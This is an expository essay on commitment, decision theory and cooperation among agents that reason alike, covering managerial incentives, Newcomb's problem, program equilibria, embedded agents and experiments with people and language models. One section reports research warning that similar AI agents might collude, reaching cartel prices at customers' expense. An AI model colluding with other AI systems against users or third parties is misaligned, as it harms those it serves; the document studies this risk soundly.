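Suppose one owner in the output game hires a manager to choose the firm's output, and rewards the manager for profit plus a bonus of 3 for each unit sold, which the rival can see. If the firm produces x and its rival y, the manager maximises x(12 − x − y) + 3x, and so chooses x = 7.5 − y/2 instead of 6 − y/2. The rival still maximises profit and produces 6 − x/2. The firm therefore produces 6 and the rival 3, as if the owner had committed to 6 in advance, and the owner's profit rises from 16 to 18.

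The owner can offset the bonus with a lower fixed salary, so that total pay is no more than the manager could earn elsewhere. Only the ratio of the two incentives affects output, so a manager who gets 1% of profit and 0.03 per unit makes the same choice as one who gets all the profit and 3 per unit.

The rival's owner can do this too. If the two bonuses are b₁ and b₂, the first firm produces 4 + (2b₁ − b₂)/3 and the price is 4 − (b₁ + b₂)/3. The first owner's profit, output times price, is highest when b₁ = 3 − b₂/4. When both owners choose their bonuses this way, each pays 2.4.

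| Bonuses per unit | Outputs | Owners' profits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 and 4 | 16 and 16 |
| 3 and none | 6 and 3 | 18 and 9 |
| 2.4 and 2.4 | 4.8 and 4.8 | 11.52 and 11.52 |

An owner who dropped the bonus while the other kept paying 2.4 per unit would earn only 10.24, so neither gains by dropping it alone. Two firms that use LOLA produce the same outputs as two firms whose owners both pay this bonus, because LOLA's extra term affects each firm as the bonus does.

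*Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) works out the general case. In its model, owners who care only about profit almost never tell their managers to maximise it. They reward sales revenue as well as profit, which makes a manager act as if production cost less than it does. If the price is a − bQ, where Q is total output, and each unit costs c, each owner's profit falls from (a − c)²/9b to 2(a − c)²/25b. With the output game's numbers, that is the fall from 16 to 11.52.

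When firms compete by setting prices for similar but not identical products, the owners reward their managers for restraint instead. A manager who charges more leads the rival to charge more too, and both owners gain. Suppose production is free and each firm sells 12 units minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. With profit-maximising managers, each firm charges 4 and earns 32. If each owner penalises sales by the amount that is best given the other's penalty, each firm charges about 4.36 and earns about 33.3.

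These results depend on each manager knowing the other's incentives. A secret bonus would make the manager produce too much without making the rival produce less. Fershtman and Judd point out that a manager ordered to produce a fixed amount would not react to a rival's bonus. They therefore assume that demand or costs are uncertain when the owners write the contracts, which gives owners a reason to leave managers some discretion. The objective that best serves an owner differs from the owner's own payoff when there are a few rivals who know one another's incentives. As the number of firms grows, the best contract approaches profit maximisation, and a monopolist has no reason to use anything else.

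### Preferences that others can see

Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed in 1992 that preferences evolve according to the material success of the people who hold them. People choose what they prefer, but how fast a preference spreads depends on what its holders earn, and they may care about something else.

Suppose that random pairs from a large population play the output game, and that everyone enjoys producing for its own sake, as if each unit brought an extra 2.4. Each player produces 4.8 and earns a profit of 11.52. If a newcomer cared only about profit and partners could see this, the partner would produce 5.6 and the newcomer 3.2, and the newcomer would earn only 10.24. If partners could not see it, the partner would still produce 4.8, and the newcomer would produce 3.6 and earn 12.96, so concern for profit alone would spread.

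More generally, researchers have found that evolution usually favours preferences other than material self-interest when people meet at random and know each other's preferences, but tends to favour self-interest when preferences are private. Which preferences evolve therefore depends largely on how well others can see what an agent wants and how easily the agent can fake those wants.

### Constrained maximisation

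David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) bases a theory of morality on partial visibility of this kind. A *straightforward maximiser* always takes the action with the highest expected payoff. A *constrained maximiser* cooperates with people who seem likely to cooperate in return, and defects against everyone else. Gauthier considered a single prisoner's dilemma, with no later round in which to punish defection. He assumed that people are *translucent*, meaning that others can often, but not always, tell which disposition they have.

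Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. When two of them meet, they recognise each other with probability p and both cooperate; otherwise both defect. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, the constrained maximiser mistakenly cooperates with probability q, and the other defects. With the standard payoffs, their average earnings are:

| | Meeting a constrained maximiser | Meeting a straightforward maximiser |
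|---|---|---|
| Constrained maximiser earns | 1 + 2p | 1 − q |
| Straightforward maximiser earns | 1 + 4q | 1 |

Weighting the columns by r and 1 − r gives the constrained maximiser 1 + 2pr − q(1 − r) and the straightforward maximiser 1 + 4qr. The constrained maximiser therefore does better when

p/q > (1 + 3r)/(2r)

If half the population is constrained, constrained maximisers do better than straightforward ones only if they recognise one another more than 2.5 times as often as they are exploited. If only a tenth is constrained, the ratio must exceed 6.5. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.2, the ratio is 3. Constrained maximisers then average 1.5 and straightforward ones 1.4 when half the population is constrained, but 0.94 and 1.08 when only a tenth is. Constrained maximisers therefore need very good judgement when they are few, while in a population that is almost entirely constrained the ratio has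 to be only slightly above 2.

Franssen's *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (1994) refined the model to allow for accidental exploitation, but argued that it still does not show that constrained maximisation is a rational strategic choice. The model may apply only to one person joining a population of simple rule-followers. If everyone chose a disposition at once, r would depend on their choices, and no one could take it as given.

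Constrained maximisation is also hard to define when two constrained maximisers meet, since each would cooperate only if the other would. Peter Danielson wrote computer programs that approximate the rule and cooperate with their own copies by reading one another's code.

### Parfit's island

Gauthier also claimed that it is rational to act on the best disposition to have, even when the act itself makes the agent worse off. Derek Parfit replied in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* that it can be rational to acquire a disposition and still irrational to act on it.

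Parfit imagines two people on a desert island who can read each other's intentions. One tries to enslave the other by regularly threatening to set off a bomb. The other becomes someone who ignores threats, which is the only way to stay free. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless the second hands over a coconut. The disposition to ignore threats was worth acquiring, but acting on it now would kill them both.

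Gauthier at first accepted that ignoring the threat would be rational, writing "We are unmoved." He later added the condition that the agent must still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition had made their life go better. Parfit changed the story to meet this condition. In his new version, the disposition once saved the threat-ignorer's life, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. The disposition has been beneficial on balance, so on Gauthier's revised view it is still rational to refuse the coconut and die moments before rescue.

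Gauthier could reply that a disposition has to be beneficial at the time of acting. This deals with the coconut example, but it undermines the defence of promises. A trustworthy character helps people while they negotiate an agreement. Once the other side has done its part, someone who could break the promise quickly and secretly would be better off without that character. The second mover in the dilemma is in this position after the first mover has cooperated.

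In a debate about nuclear deterrence, David Lewis argued that it could be rational to intend to retaliate and still irrational to do it. Gauthier disagreed, holding that anyone who accepts a policy as rational can't consistently reject the actions it requires. Parfit objected that a policy of this kind requires only the disposition, and that the acts are unwelcome side effects. Suppose a robber threatens a man's children to make him open his safe, and the man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber sees this, realises that threats are now useless, and prepares to leave. Meanwhile, the man burns his own manuscripts. It was rational to take the drug, even though burning the manuscripts is a side effect that does no good.

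Parfit has the stronger argument about which acts are rational, but most of Gauthier's practical advice still stands. The ordinary theory of self-interest also recommends acquiring a beneficial disposition, since acquiring it is an act with good consequences. The harder question is whether people can acquire a disposition while believing that it would be irrational to act on it. Gauthier thought that nobody could sincerely intend to retaliate while believing that retaliation would be irrational. Parfit allowed that acquiring such a disposition might take drugs, hypnosis or a false belief about what is rational. Someone who builds a machine to play second in the dilemma can avoid the problem, because a machine can copy the first player's move without believing anything about whether copying is rational.

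## Choosing when other agents reason alike

The copying machine has to see the first player's move before matching it. Two copies of one computer program can make matching moves without any contact, because both apply the same reasoning to the same situation. Each copy's choice is then evidence about the other's choice but does not influence it. Decision theorists disagree about whether a self-interested agent should act on such evidence.

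### The twin dilemma

In the *twin Prisoner's Dilemma*, a program plays one round of the standard dilemma against an exact copy of itself. It has proof that the other player is a copy, the two can't communicate, and each cares only about its own payoff. The case goes back to a 1979 paper by the philosopher David Lewis.

*Causal decision theory* evaluates an act by what it would cause. The program's move has no effect on the copy's, so a causal reasoner assigns the same probability q to the copy's cooperation whichever act it is evaluating. Defecting is then better by 1 + q, as in any single round of the dilemma, even if q is 1.

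*Evidential decision theory* evaluates an act by how good it would be to learn that one had done it. If the program cooperates, its copy has probably cooperated too. Let m be the chance that the two choices match, whichever choice the program makes:

Cooperate: 3m + 0(1 − m) = 3m

Defect: 1m + 5(1 − m) = 5 − 4m

Cooperating is better when 7m is more than 5, so m must be above 5/7, or about 71%.

| Chance of a matching choice | Cooperating earns | Defecting earns |
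|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 5/7 | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 100% | 3 | 1 |

Lewis argued that the dilemma is a form of *Newcomb's problem*, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. A predictor examines a person and then puts a million dollars in a closed box if it expects the person to take only that box. It leaves the box empty if it expects the person also to take an open box containing a thousand dollars. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, then under evidential reasoning taking one box is worth $900,000 on average and taking both is worth $101,000. Causal reasoning favours taking both, because the contents of the closed box are already fixed and the open box always adds a thousand dollars. In the dilemma, the copy's cooperation corresponds to the million and the gain from defecting corresponds to the thousand.

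In 1983, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter reached the evidential answer by a different argument. He argued that all players in a symmetric game have the same reasons, so if they are rational they will all reach the same conclusion. Each should therefore pick the move that is best if everyone picks it. He called this *superrationality* and tried it on twenty friends, using the standard payoffs in dollars. Each friend made one choice, which counted against all nineteen others. If they had all cooperated, each would have won $57. Although they all had the same reasons, fourteen defected and won $43 each, while six cooperated and won $15 each.

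### Managing the news

Suppose the copy has already moved and its choice is in a sealed envelope. A friend who had seen the choice and wanted the player to do well would recommend defecting, whatever the copy had chosen. Lewis accused evidential reasoners of "managing the news", meaning that they choose an act because it would be a sign of a good outcome, even if it does nothing to cause that outcome.

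Suppose a gene causes both heart disease and a taste for coffee, and coffee itself is harmless. Giving up coffee would be evidence that a person lacks the gene, but it would not change their genes, so it seems foolish to give up a harmless pleasure for that reason. Critics charge that evidential reasoning recommends doing so. Its defenders reply that it does not, because the gene affects the choice through a craving, which a person can notice before deciding. Once they know they have the craving, drinking coffee gives them no further evidence about their genes.

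Defenders also point out that two copies of an evidential reasoner earn 3 each, while two copies of a causal reasoner earn 1 each. Causal theorists reply that the evidential reasoner was lucky in its partner. It faced a cooperator and could have earned 5 by defecting, while the causal reasoner faced a defector and did as well as it could. The two sides agree that if the program could choose its way of reasoning before anyone copied it, even a causal reasoner would choose to become a cooperator, because that choice would causally determine how both copies play. Parfit's distinction between a disposition worth acquiring and an act worth doing applies here too.

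Causal and evidential reasoners disagree about what to hold fixed when comparing the two acts. Causal reasoners hold the copy's move fixed, as external regret does with an opponent's moves, so they compare outcomes that include 5 and 0, which exact copies that don't randomise can never reach. Evidential reasoners hold fixed the match between the two moves. Meulemans and colleagues argue that the causal method suits an agent that is outside the system it is modelling and whose acts are interventions on that system. A program playing its copy is part of the system, and so is its deliberation. This is a good argument for using one's own choice to predict the copy's, but a causal reasoner can accept the prediction and still deny that it is a reason to cooperate.

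Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed *functional decision theory* in 2017. An agent following it chooses the output of its decision procedure that would have the best results, given that every copy of the procedure produces the same output. Such an agent cooperates with a copy of itself. But a deterministic program has only one output, so applying the theory requires an account of what would be true if it had produced a different one. Meulemans and colleagues point out that nobody has yet given this a well-defined mathematical meaning.

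### Which correlation counts

Few real players are exact copies of each other, and a correlation between similar players may disappear once a player knows more about itself. Suppose players meet in pairs. In half the pairs, both players are trusting and each cooperates 95% of the time, while in the other half, both are wary and each cooperates 5% of the time. Given their shared temperament, the two players choose independently. Their choices match in 90.5% of pairs, well above 5/7. A player who knows only this should cooperate on evidential grounds, since cooperating has an expected payoff of 2.7 and defecting 1.4.

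Now suppose the player knows that she is trusting. Her partner is then trusting too, and will cooperate with probability 95% whatever she does. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 2.85 and defecting 4.8, so an evidential reasoner should now defect too. The 90.5% figure is still correct for the population, but it is not the relevant one when she chooses.

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) builds this point into the definition of Newcomb's problem. The definition requires that, given the choice a person makes, nothing they know while deliberating changes their estimate of the chance that the predictor is right. Neal argues that a predictor using ordinary statistics about people could meet this condition well enough for the two theories to disagree, and that in such realistic cases taking both boxes is clearly right.

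Neal treats near-perfect prediction differently because he thinks it would require simulating the person's thoughts. If such a simulation is conscious, the person deciding can't tell whether they are the original or the simulation. If they are the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put the million in, so causal reasoning also recommends taking one box. Neal does not extend this argument to the Prisoner's Dilemma, where he holds that defecting is right. Neither copy in the twin dilemma is a simulation that determines the other's move, so a causal reasoner has no similar reason to cooperate.

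A program's choice stays correlated with its exact copy's even when the program knows its own inclinations, because the copy notices the same things about itself at every step of the argument, including the last. The evidential case is therefore strong for exact copies and much weaker for players who only have a record of choosing alike.

### Equilibria when choices depend on each other

A Nash equilibrium assumes that players choose independently. Wolfgang Spohn, a philosopher, introduced *dependency equilibria* in 2003 to show how cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma could be rational, as Portakal and Windisch (2024), in *Dependency equilibria*, recount. A dependency equilibrium is a joint probability distribution over all the players' moves. Every move that a player makes with positive probability must have the highest expected payoff, given that the player makes it. The following distribution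 is one for the standard dilemma:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 2/7 | 1/7 |
| First player defects | 1/7 | 3/7 |

When the first player cooperates, the second cooperates two-thirds of the time, and the first player gets 2 on average. When the first player defects, the second cooperates a quarter of the time, and the first player still gets 2 on average. Neither move is better news than the other, and the same is true for the second player.

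The case where both players are certain to cooperate is harder to assess, because neither ever defects, so the probability of what the other player does given a defection is undefined. Spohn treats this case as the limit of distributions in which defection is rare. If the rare defections always happen together, a defector expects 1 and a cooperator 3, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. If they happen independently, a defector expects nearly 5, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. In the limit, both players always cooperate under either pattern, so we can't tell from the record of their play which pattern is right.

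Dependency equilibria are also numerous. According to *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025), a typical game has only isolated Nash equilibria, but its dependency equilibria belong to a set of much higher dimension. The paper studies an intermediate concept in which only some players' choices may depend on one another. *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) notes that, under Spohn's definition, every Nash equilibrium of a game with two players and two actions is also a dependency equilibrium, so mutual defection qualifies too. *Geometry of Dependency Equilibria* (2022) quotes Spohn's warning that computing these equilibria "seems to be a messy business". The larger gap is that the definition allows any pattern of dependence, regardless of its source.

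### Reading the other player's code

Transparency can make one agent's choice depend on another's. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed in 2004 that each player submit a program that can read the other's source code before it moves. Suppose both submit this one: "If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate; otherwise defect." Both cooperate and earn 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and that player earns at most 1. The two programs therefore form a *program equilibrium*. Even a causal reasoner can accept this result, because changing one's program changes what the other program does.

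A rule that requires identical text is fragile, since an extra space would lead both programs to defect. Mihaly Barasz and colleagues suggested in 2014 that a program should cooperate if it can prove that the other will cooperate, and they used a theorem of mathematical logic to show that two such programs cooperate with each other. Another approach is to cooperate with a small probability, say 10%, and otherwise to simulate the other program and copy its move. When two such programs meet, each may simulate the other simulating it, and so on, but the chain ends after about ten levels on average, and both always cooperate. A program that always defects earns 5 against this one a tenth of the time and 1 otherwise, or 1.4 on average. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) cites tournaments from 2013 and 2014 in which programmers tried out such ideas. As with the folk theorem, many outcomes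 are possible in equilibrium, including one in which both programs always defect.

Players may be unwilling to publish their code. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues replaced the code with a single number that measures how different the two players' policies are. Each player's policy responds to this number. For example, suppose each player submits a cut-off and cooperates if the reported difference is no higher than it. The report is twice the gap between the cut-offs, plus a random number between 0 and 1. If both submit 1, both always cooperate. If one player submits 0.9 instead, every report rises by 0.2. Both then cooperate 70% of the time, the player who submitted 0.9 defects alone 10% of the time, and both defect 20% of the time. The player who submitted 0.9 averages 2.8, less than the 3 from cooperating. If the report contained only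 half the gap, the same player would average 3.1, so the report must react strongly enough to a small departure from cooperation to make that departure unprofitable.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, define an equilibrium for players who have only a similarity score. When a player considers changing its strategy, it assumes that the other makes the same change with probability b and otherwise stays put. The strategy is in equilibrium if no change looks profitable on this assumption. If b is 0, this is a Nash equilibrium. If b is 1, the players choose whatever is best when everyone does it, as Hofstadter recommended. In the output game, each firm produces 12/(3 + b):

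| Similarity b | Output of each firm | Price | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 3.43 | 5.14 | 17.63 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 18 |

Two identical firms thus reach the cartel outcome without agreements or threats, and their customers pay higher prices. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar AI agents might collude against users or third parties.

In the standard dilemma, full cooperation is an equilibrium of this kind if b is at least 2/3. The earlier threshold of 5/7 applied to the chance that two choices match, not to b. When b is between 0 and 1, some games have no equilibrium of this kind.

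### Agents that predict themselves

In all these proposals, the players either know how their choices are related or receive a signal about it. Meulemans and colleagues ask how an agent could work this out for itself. They start from AIXI, the ideal learner that considers every computable environment but treats its own policy as outside those environments. An *embedded* agent instead considers possible *universes*, each containing both the agent's own policy and the rest of the world. It predicts its own actions and observations, and learns from both.

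For each possible action, the agent updates its beliefs as if it had just seen itself take that action, then predicts the rewards that would follow. It picks the action with the highest predicted total. This method is evidential because an action can raise the expected reward either through its effects or by being evidence that the agent lives in a better universe.

Meulemans and colleagues call two agents *functionally similar* if information about one agent's policy is also information about the other's. Let w(π, ν) be the prior weight of the universe that combines the agent's policy π with the environment ν, which includes the other agents. Let w(π) and w(ν) be the total weights of all universes with that policy and with that environment. The degree of similarity in bits is

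S = log₂ [w(π, ν) / (w(π) w(ν))]

Suppose the agent thinks each player is equally likely to be a cooperator or a defector, and that the two are 90% likely to be the same. It then gives "both cooperate" a probability of 45%, compared with 25% if it treated the players as independent. The ratio is 1.8, so S is about 0.85 bits. If the agent did treat them as independent, S would be zero and it would behave just like an agent that leaves itself out of its model.

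The correlation comes from a preference for simple hypotheses. Like AIXI, the embedded agent halves a universe's weight for each extra bit in its shortest program. If describing one agent takes 100 bits, describing two unrelated agents takes about 200, but describing two copies takes little more than 100 because the program can run the same description twice. Meulemans and colleagues prove that with such a prior, an agent's beliefs about itself and about the world are never independent, and that S has no upper bound across pairs of policy and environment.

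They take this as a reason to give a large initial weight to the hypothesis that the other agent is a copy. That seems too strong. A universe with a copy is far more likely than a universe with any *particular* different agent, but there are vastly many different agents, and their weights add up. A simplicity prior guarantees the copy hypothesis a reasonable starting weight, but not one above one half.

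A modest weight can be enough if the agents play repeatedly. In an example from Meulemans and colleagues, applied here to the payoffs of the standard dilemma, two identical agents care only about the current round. Each starts out believing there is a 10% chance that the other is a copy and a 90% chance that it is an unrelated agent, equally likely to cooperate or defect in at least the first few rounds.

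| Round | Chance that the other is a copy | Cooperating earns | Defecting earns | Both agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.65 | 2.80 | Defect |
| 2 | 18% | 1.77 | 2.64 | Defect |
| 3 | 31% | 1.96 | 2.38 | Defect |
| 4 | 47% | 2.21 | 2.06 | Cooperate |
| 5 | 64% | 2.46 | 1.72 | Cooperate |

The agents always make the same move because they are copies. An unrelated agent would match only half the time, so each match doubles the odds that the other is a copy. By round 4, cooperating is worthwhile because it is strong enough evidence that the other agent will also cooperate. Neither agent gives any weight to later rounds, so this is not reciprocity. But if each agent thought that half of all unrelated agents always defect, its estimate of the chance that the other is a copy could never rise above 18%, and both would defect forever.

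### What the agents converge to

Meulemans and colleagues define two kinds of equilibrium for such agents. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is best given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about what its actions are evidence of, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. In an *embedded equilibrium*, the agents also share one distribution over possible universes and use it to infer what would be true if they took actions they never take. Mutual cooperation between twins can be an equilibrium of both kinds. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because that concept has a device suggest an action to each player and assumes that if one player ignores the suggestion, the others still follow theirs.

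The main theorem covers infinitely repeated games in which all agents see every move and know their own payoffs. It has three conditions:

- Each agent's prior has a grain of truth, which here means giving weight to the actual universe, including the agent itself.
- Each agent gives every possible finite history a positive probability, so that it can always ask what an action would be evidence of.
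- Each agent finds the exact best policy for its beliefs.

Play then comes arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium, with probability arbitrarily close to 1. If all the agents also have the same beliefs about universes, play comes close to an embedded equilibrium. This extends Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, which covers the special case where each agent's beliefs about itself and the others are independent.

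Neither result implies that agents will cooperate, since they can also converge to mutual defection. Which outcome they reach depends on their priors, as in the example. The problem with Spohn's limits also arises here, because once two agents always cooperate, they get no evidence about what a defection would reveal. Kalai and Lehrer could correct mistaken beliefs about unreached situations without changing how anyone played. Meulemans and colleagues prove that this is no longer always possible, since some subjective embedded equilibria lead to play that no embedded equilibrium produces.

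The guarantee rules out almost nothing when agents must also learn the rewards or can see only part of what happens. Any set of deterministic policies, however bad, is then a subjective embedded equilibrium for some beliefs. A dogmatic prior is again the cause, but an embedded agent may treat its own departure from routine as evidence that its universe has terrible rewards.

Meulemans and colleagues satisfy the grain-of-truth condition for a large class of universes by using either a reflective oracle or a new device, the *reflective universal inductor*. Programs can query the inductor for its predictions, which already account for programs that consult it. All the agents must share one oracle or inductor, and no computer can run either exactly.

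### From ideal agents to trained ones

The theory therefore shows that evidential cooperation is consistent. Ideal agents can predict themselves and one another without contradiction, discover that they are alike, and cooperate for purely selfish reasons. It does not show that trained systems will cooperate this way. Meulemans and colleagues see a resemblance between these agents and language models, which also predict actions and observations in a single sequence. But developers train language models by small adjustments on batches of data, not by exact Bayesian updating over all computable universes. Meulemans and colleagues leave open how much of the theory holds for approximations.

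Two copies of a Q-learner can learn to defect against each other in a prisoner's dilemma, even though they run the same code. Each explores at random, independently of the other, so their moves differ in many rounds. Over these varied rounds, defection earns each of them more, whichever move the other makes.

Kundu and colleagues told nine language models how similar they were to the other player, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and had each model play a single round of the dilemma ten times at each level. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, completing the switch somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, treating the other player as a separate decision-maker even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, its highest rate, but never cooperated above that level. The older GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection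 throughout.

The models' written reasoning suggests that the cooperation was largely self-interested. They regularly mentioned maximising their own payoff and seldom the players' combined welfare. Arguments like Hofstadter's became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of cases. The models interpreted the score differently. Many took 70% to mean that the other player would match their move 70% of the time and otherwise defect, while a few assumed that it would otherwise do the opposite. In the standard dilemma, the first reading justifies cooperating when the score is above 1/3, and the second only when it is above 5/7.

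Other work supports this. Kundu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Za, Panos and Cuheln, which found that models' cooperation depends on whether they expect the other player to reason as they do, rather than on whether it is the same model. They also cite Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models tend to favour evidential decision theory more. In a 2026 follow-up, Meulemans and colleagues had language models infer similarity from past interactions instead of giving them a similarity score.

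The models were much worse at judging whether a similarity score was relevant. Kundu and colleagues told five of them that the score came from a particular test, such as one on moral dilemmas, scientific knowledge or personality. The choice of test made little difference. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 even cooperated based on scores that came from comparing random coin tosses. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly treated those scores as noise, but when the score was 100% they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively. A matching record of coin tosses is no evidence about the other player's next move, so these models should have defected on both evidential and causal grounds.

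## Where the comparison with human choosers breaks down

Comparing AI agents with "human rationality" can mean comparing them with the ideal chooser of economic theory or with actual people. The ideal chooser has consistent preferences, maximises expected utility and can follow any chain of reasoning. Language models that cooperate because two records of coin tosses match are not reasoning like this ideal chooser. Actual people often don't either, and may do none of these things, so researchers have to observe what they do.

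The psychologist Andrew Colman (2003), in *Cooperation, psychological game theory, and limitations of rationality in social interaction*, treats game theory primarily as a theory of what players should choose if they want to maximise their payoffs. It predicts behaviour only if we also assume that people try to do the best for themselves. Colman argues that the theory fails both because people sometimes don't choose what it prescribes and because in some games it doesn't prescribe a choice.

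### Dilemmas between strangers

In *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) paid people to play prisoner's dilemmas online, each only once and with an anonymous partner. Mutual cooperation paid 500 points in all eight payoff tables, while the other three payoffs varied. Participants first answered questions that checked whether they understood the payoffs, then chose between options neutrally labelled A and B. Those who played all eight games learned nothing about other people's choices until the end, when the computer picked one game at random for payment.

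Defection is dominant in all eight games, so a player who cared only about money would never cooperate. The game closest to the standard dilemma paid a lone defector 800, a lone cooperator 20, and each player 200 if both defected.

| Participants | Number | Games each person played | Cooperation across the eight games | Cooperation in the game closest to the standard dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
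| Nottingham students | 162 | 8 | 28–49% | 38% |
| Online workers | 160 | 8 | 40–60% | 40% |
| Online workers, second study | 1,609 | 1 | 47–64% | 53% |

A quarter of the students always defected and 8% always cooperated. The rest cooperated in some games and defected in others. In all three samples, people cooperated more when mutual cooperation paid much more than mutual defection. A greater temptation to defect reduced cooperation, but only among people who played several games and could compare them. The loss from cooperating alone had no clear effect.

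Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, had instead found, from 96 dilemma studies with more than 3,500 participants, that the risk of cooperating alone best explained why cooperation varied across one-shot games. Gächter and colleagues reanalysed those data and found that the effect of risk shrinks and loses statistical significance when the sample includes only games in which mutual cooperation gives the highest total payoff. That restriction left only 36 games, but their own experiments changed one incentive at a time, which makes those experiments better evidence about games like the standard dilemma.

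Participants who expected their partner to cooperate were more likely to cooperate themselves, although defecting pays more whatever the partner does. They may have wanted to return a favour they expected, or they may have assumed that others would behave as they did. Neither explanation shows that people fail to maximise utility, because a payoff table that lists only money leaves out whatever else they care about. A theorist who uses such a table has therefore misdescribed the game they are playing.

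People also depart from backward induction. In the *centipede game*, two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or continue. Each time a player continues, that player loses 1 and the other gains 10. Both start with nothing, and if they continue all four times, they end with 18 each. But the second player could get 19 by stopping at the last move. The first player, foreseeing this, would stop one move earlier, and the same reasoning leads back to the first move, where stopping leaves both with nothing. Colman reports that in experiments the great majority continue at the first move, and a substantial minority continue even at the last.

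Colman suspects that the theory itself breaks down in this game. The theory assumes that both players know each other to be rational, and it follows that the first player should stop. If she continued anyway, the second player would have seen her do something that a rational player never does under the theory, and he could no longer use it to predict her moves. She therefore can't work out how he would respond. If she thought there was more than one chance in ten that he would continue too, she would do better to continue.

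### Two-thirds of the average

In 1997, readers of three publications entered contests to guess two-thirds of the average guess. Each reader submitted a number no higher than 100, and the closest entry won a prize, such as two plane tickets or several hundred dollars. *One, Two, (Three), Infinity* (Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues, 1999) compares the results.

The average can't exceed 100, so guessing more than 66.7 makes no sense. If everybody sees this, neither does guessing more than 44.4. Repeating the step forever leaves only the lowest permitted number, which was 0 or 1, depending on the contest. Similar reasoning led the two firms in the output game to produce 4 each.

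| Publication | Entries | Average | Winning number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Financial Times* (Britain) | 1,476 | 18.91 | 13 |
| *Expansión* (Spain) | 3,696 | 25.47 | 16.99 |
| *Spektrum der Wissenschaft* (Germany) | 2,728 | 22.08 | 14.7 |

Many readers chose about 33, which is the best reply if everyone else guesses at random and averages 50. Many others chose either about 22, which is the best reply to 33, or a number at the bottom of the range. Readers seem to have reasoned for one, two or perhaps three steps, or to have continued until they reached the bottom of the range.

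Readers who worked out the equilibrium did not win by choosing it. Nagel and colleagues examined 50 comments in which German readers described it. Of these readers, 21 chose a number from 0 to 1. The other 29 chose higher numbers, apparently to allow for readers who would reason less far, but the 50 averaged only 6. Testing the game on other people was more useful. Half of the 21 German readers who said they had done this chose a number between 12 and 17, compared with 14% of all German entrants. One of them ran an online contest with 150 people, submitted 14.2 and narrowly missed the prize.

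These readers followed Kadane and Larkey's advice to treat the other players' choices as an empirical question. This worked because one entry among thousands barely moves the average and the other entrants did not know about the trial runs. The best number also depends on who is playing. Nobody chose 0 in four laboratory sessions with undergraduates in Bonn, but 20% to 40% did in groups made up mainly of game theorists, economists or students of game theory.

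### High or Low

In the Hi-Lo game, two players each choose High or Low without communicating. They get 6 each if both choose High, 3 each if both choose Low, and nothing otherwise. *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* (Gold and Colman, 2018) reports that virtually everyone chooses High in experiments. People coordinate even when neither outcome is better. When Schelling asked people to match an unseen partner by choosing heads or tails, 86% chose heads, and 87% did in a later English study. At those rates, two strangers match about three times in four.

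Standard theory has trouble justifying the choice of High, even though it hardly seems to need a justification. High is the better choice if the other player is more than one-third likely to choose it. The other player is in the same position, so each has a reason to choose High only if the other does. Both choosing Low is also a Nash equilibrium. Harsanyi and Selten added a principle that rational players choose an equilibrium that is better for everyone, but admitted it was only a temporary solution.

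A player might instead treat the other's choice as a coin toss, so that High is worth 3 on average and Low 1.5. Colman calls this a fallacy because the other player can follow the same argument and would then be certain to choose High, which contradicts the assumption of a coin toss. The objection is correct but does little to undermine the choice, since High is even better against someone who is certain to choose it. A more serious problem for the coin toss as an explanation of what people do comes from *Focal Points Revisited*, in which Bardsley and Ule tested it against a rival explanation using games where the two predict different choices. The results were inconsistent with choosing the best response to random play.

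### Asking "what should we do?"

The rival explanation was *team reasoning*, which the philosopher Margaret Gilbert and the economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed. Each player asks "What should we do?", finds the combination of choices that is best for the group, and does their part in it. In the Hi-Lo game, the best combination is for both to choose High. Players who know they are both reasoning this way therefore choose High, without first having to find a reason to expect the other to choose it.

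Team reasoning solves the problem by treating the pair as a single chooser that can select both moves at once. Caring about the other player does not solve it. If both players want to maximise their total payoff, the 6s become 12s and the 3s become 6s, but each still has a reason to choose High only if the other does.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a change of preferences can be enough to make cooperation rational. With the standard payoffs, the players get 5 between them if one cooperates and the other defects, compared with 2 if both defect, so a player who gives equal weight to both payoffs should cooperate whatever the other does. Gold and Colman write that this weighting turns the dilemma into a Hi-Lo game, but that is incorrect for these payoffs, because in Hi-Lo a player's best choice depends on what the other does.

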